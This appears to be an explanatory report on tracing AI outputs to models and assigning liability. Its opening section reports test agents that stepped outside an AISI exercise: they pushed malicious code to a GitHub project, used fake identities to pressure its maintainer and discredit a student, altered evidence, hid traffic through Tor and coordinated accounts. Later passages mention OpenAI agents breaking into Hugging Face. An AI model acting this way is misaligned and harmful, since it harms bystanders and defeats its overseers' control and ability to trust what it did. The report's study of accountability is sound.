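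### A test that reached a real project

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

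In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Outsiders could judge the code without knowing who had written it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent responded by trying to discredit Demir from a second account, but the maintainer rejected the code.

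Working out which model had written the code would have been much harder. The agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a later visitor would have seen altered evidence. It also left instructions for other agents to reuse its accounts, and some did, so one account could contain the work of several runs. And it used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which means GitHub's connection records might not have led back to AISI.

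The agent's use of Tor also exposed it to AISI, whose security monitoring flagged the traffic. Staff read the transcripts and knew which model had produced each one, so they needed no fingerprint. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anyone watching the test. Records identify a source only if someone has a reason to look at them, and AISI is now auditing older tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

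A perfect attribution method that recognised Mythos 5 from the GitHub comments alone would have pointed to Anthropic, which had trained the model but was not running it. AISI had set the task and opened the internet connection, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. Identifying the model that wrote the comments does not settle how to divide responsibility between the two organisations.

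Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which the model did not act as intended, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reviewed the transcripts of all nine Mythos 5 runs. For the separate incidents in its own tests, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. Such access lets reviewers check a company's account of which model did what, but only if the company agrees to grant it.

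### A proof credited to an internal model

Internal models also produce work that their developers want to publicise, such as the proof about the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic published on 2 December. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits computer-checked proofs, rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three independent proof-checking programs accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem and that the proof used only three standard axioms.

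*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) raises two questions: whether the problem has been solved, and whether an AI solved it. Anyone with the files can check the proof, but checking it can't show who wrote it, because the proof would be just as valid if a person had. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model and says that its researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation, but outsiders cannot measure how much each contributed.

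Earlier, in August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Two outside experts examined the paper, but they too could assess only the mathematics.

OpenAI had nothing to gain by admitting the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that credits its model with solving a famous problem has something to gain, so its word is weaker evidence. Anthropic could support the claim by letting an outside reviewer read the full transcripts, or give the model comparable problems and watch it work. The difficulty matters beyond deciding who gets credit, because a regulator faces it too when trying to find out what unreleased models can do.

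### Reporting duties that begin with the developer

Cebrian and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, implicitly assume that someone can identify the model behind an output. That is a fair criticism of any rule that starts with an anonymous text and requires someone to trace its source. But developers know what models they have, so a rule can instead require them to report what those models did.

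Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice for these models, separate from the one on marking AI content, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report must name the model involved.

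These deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, so they still depend on someone making the connection. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. A five-day deadline counted from the end of the intrusion would have passed on 18 July, before OpenAI suspected anything. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found the matching credentials, the deadline would have been 25 July. Under the code, signatories should also look for incidents in outside sources such as media and police reports. If OpenAI had compared Hugging Face's disclosure with its own test logs on 17 July, it might have made the connection three days sooner.

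It is less clear whether the EU duty covers a model like OpenAI's prototype. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market. One of its recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The prototype carried out most of the attack, but the duty would more clearly cover GPT-5.6's part because that model was already on sale.

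California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal models more directly. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an authority within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

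However, the law defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents certainly got round its controls, but a company's lawyers could reasonably decide that no report was due because the agents did not use deception or because the risk was not high enough.

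New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law after amendments in 2026, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws place these duties on developers. AISI had trained none of the models in its test, so it would have had no duty to report under any of the laws, although it held the transcripts. A small company with a private fine-tune would usually not be covered either.

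The reports would not let outsiders identify a source. California exempts them from public records requests, and a summary of internal risks contains no sample outputs. But the authority learns from them which developers are using powerful unreleased models, so after an unexplained attack it could ask each of those developers to search its logs. Investigators who had ruled out every known model would then have a list of companies to question, which Hugging Face did not have on 16 July.

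### When the culprit is one of several

The Record noted that the attack on Hugging Face was likely to raise questions about liability, though OpenAI's statement settled who had been running the models. A claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the harm, and a finding of "none of these" doesn't identify a defendant. Courts have relaxed this rule in a few situations, and two California cases are the usual starting points.

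In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Summers could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held that each hunter had to prove he was not the cause, and that both were liable if neither could. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

Alternative liability could apply to AI if, for example, a service sent each request to one of two models, both developers had carelessly left out the same safeguard, and the service had lost the record of which model gave a harmful answer. But the doctrine requires every defendant to have been at fault, and a developer is not at fault merely because its model could have written the text. It also works best when the person who caused the harm is certain to be in court. With a reference library of 20 models, there is no certainty that the source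 is among them, and after a result of "none of these", the most likely explanation may be that it is not.

The same difficulty arose in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The court refused to apply the rule from *Summers* because the real supplier might not have been among the handful of companies she was suing. Instead it created market-share liability. If the companies in court had together sold a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took.

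Market-share liability is the closest that liability law comes to dealing with an unknown source. It worked for the drug DES because the companies used the same formula, so each company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. AI models are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market for synthetic voices, and untraceable scam calls cost 100 people $10,000 each. Market-share liability would charge the developers $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. But if the largest developer has good safeguards and the smallest has poor ones, the largest one's system might have produced only 20 of the calls and the smallest one's 50. The largest developer would then pay for $300,000 of harm that the smallest one caused.

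A weak match could in theory correct the shares. Suppose three developers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the match is four times as likely if the recording came from the smallest developer's system as if it came from either of the others. The weights become 50, 30 and 80, which gives shares of about 31%, 19% and 50%. The calculation still divides all the responsibility among the three named developers. Allowing for an unlisted source requires an estimate of how common such sources are, and the claimant would get nothing for the share assigned to them.

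An AI developer's market share is also hard to measure. Companies could count users, revenue or words generated, and each measure would produce a different share. An open-weight model may have millions of downloads and no record of how much anyone uses it, and an internal model has no market share. New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and their makers' conduct creates different risks. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI models.

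### The EU's rules for products without a named maker

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A maker is liable for a defective product even if the maker was not careless. If the injured person cannot identify a maker, importer or similar business in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

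This suits a customer who bought an app without knowing whose model it contains, because the seller can be asked where it came from. It also gives sellers a reason to keep records of their suppliers. It doesn't help the target of an anonymous scam call, who bought nothing and has no distributor to ask.

The directive also lets a claimant who has shown that a claim is plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely.

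None of these presumptions establishes whose product it was. A developer that withholds its logs may lose the argument about whether its model was defective, but the claimant still has to connect that model to the output. Attribution may be more useful earlier, when the claimant seeks a disclosure order. A match too weak to decide the case might, together with other evidence, make the claim plausible enough for the order, and the logs could then confirm or rule out the match.

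The directive offers little help with unreleased models, because a maker can avoid liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. OpenAI could probably have made this defence for its prototype. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law anyway. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover damage to a person's reputation.

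The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for that product. A business that substantially modifies a product and sells it counts as its maker. Harvey, which fine-tuned Moonshot's open-weight model to make Tenet, would therefore probably be responsible for Tenet, whether or not Moonshot is too. If an unknown person downloads the same open-weight model and runs it at home, there may be no business to sue.

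### Depositing outputs from unreleased models

If outsiders have no reference outputs from unreleased models to compare, developers could deposit some with a trusted public body. After an incident, the body would compare the disputed output with the deposits and name a developer only if it found a good match. Developers would not have to publish anything, and their denials would be easier to check.

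A right to query a stored copy of the model would serve the body better than a fixed set of outputs, because nobody can predict which prompts a future comparison will need. This is feasible when the developer keeps the weights, as OpenAI did when it encrypted its prototype and moved it to restricted storage.

Keeping track of all the copies is harder. OpenAI reported that the prototype's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another version six days later. A developer may save hundreds of versions during training, and each one in the collection adds another chance of a false match.

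Maryland tried something similar with guns. From 2000 it required makers to supply a fired cartridge case from every new handgun sold in the state, so that police could match cases found at crime scenes to the guns that fired them. The state spent about $5 million and gathered more than 300,000 cases, but abandoned the programme in 2015 without solving a crime through it. One complaint was that searches returned too many possible matches.

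Security is the other objection. Thieves would value a collection of the strongest unreleased models far more than a warehouse of cartridge cases. Even the outputs alone could help a competitor train its own model, and outputs from a model built for hacking might include working attacks. An attacker who obtained the references could also practise imitating another developer's model. The collection would also depend on honest deposits, which are least likely to come from the developers most likely to hide an incident.

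A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Developers could keep the weights and logs of any internal model that has had internet access, for a fixed period, and let an independent examiner query the model after a serious incident. They could also give the public body a daily hash of the logs, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents. The examiner would need some reason to approach a particular developer, and internal-use reports or a weak match could help provide one.

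### Outputs, records and operators

Often the victim does not need to know which model was involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, but that did not matter because the airline was responsible for what it told customers on its website.

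Holding the operator responsible has practical advantages. The operator chose to use the model, can usually check or limit what it does, and is well placed to keep records. If the developer is at fault, the operator can bring a claim against the developer under their contract, with far better evidence than the victim has.

The rule works especially well for unreleased models, which are the hardest to attribute from their outputs. Few organisations can run one, and they do so on computers that they or a contractor control. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. In the GitHub case, AISI was the operator and had a transcript of every run. A duty to log such runs, monitor them live and compare them with reports of unexplained incidents would help identify these models more than a better classifier would.

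Anyone can collect reference outputs from the public version of an open-weight model, but the developer has no logs of what other people do with it. Tracing the output may therefore be the only way to begin an investigation. Even a result that identifies only a model family can narrow the search, for example to people who downloaded a particular fine-tune or companies that offer it as a service. Tracing is also a check on operators who deny responsibility or have destroyed their records, and it gives developers a reason to care about harm that their customers might conceal.

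Matching a text to a model family does not show who ran the model, and a developer should not have to pay merely because an anonymous text resembles its model's writing. Claude is the clearest example of this risk, since classifiers and language models attributed other companies' texts to it in several experiments. If courts treated such matches as sufficient proof of responsibility, the most imitated developers would pay for their imitators' outputs.

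Neither approach helps when someone runs a private fine-tune on their own computer and publishes the result anonymously. There may be no reference outputs, no logs and no identifiable operator. EU law already handles a comparable problem by requiring each member state to have a body, commonly funded by insurers, that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. The Product Liability Directive likewise lets member states use or create compensation schemes for victims who find no one to hold liable. A similar fund for serious injuries, paid for by a levy on AI companies, would spread the cost among them much as market-share liability does, but without requiring a court to find that any of them had produced the output.
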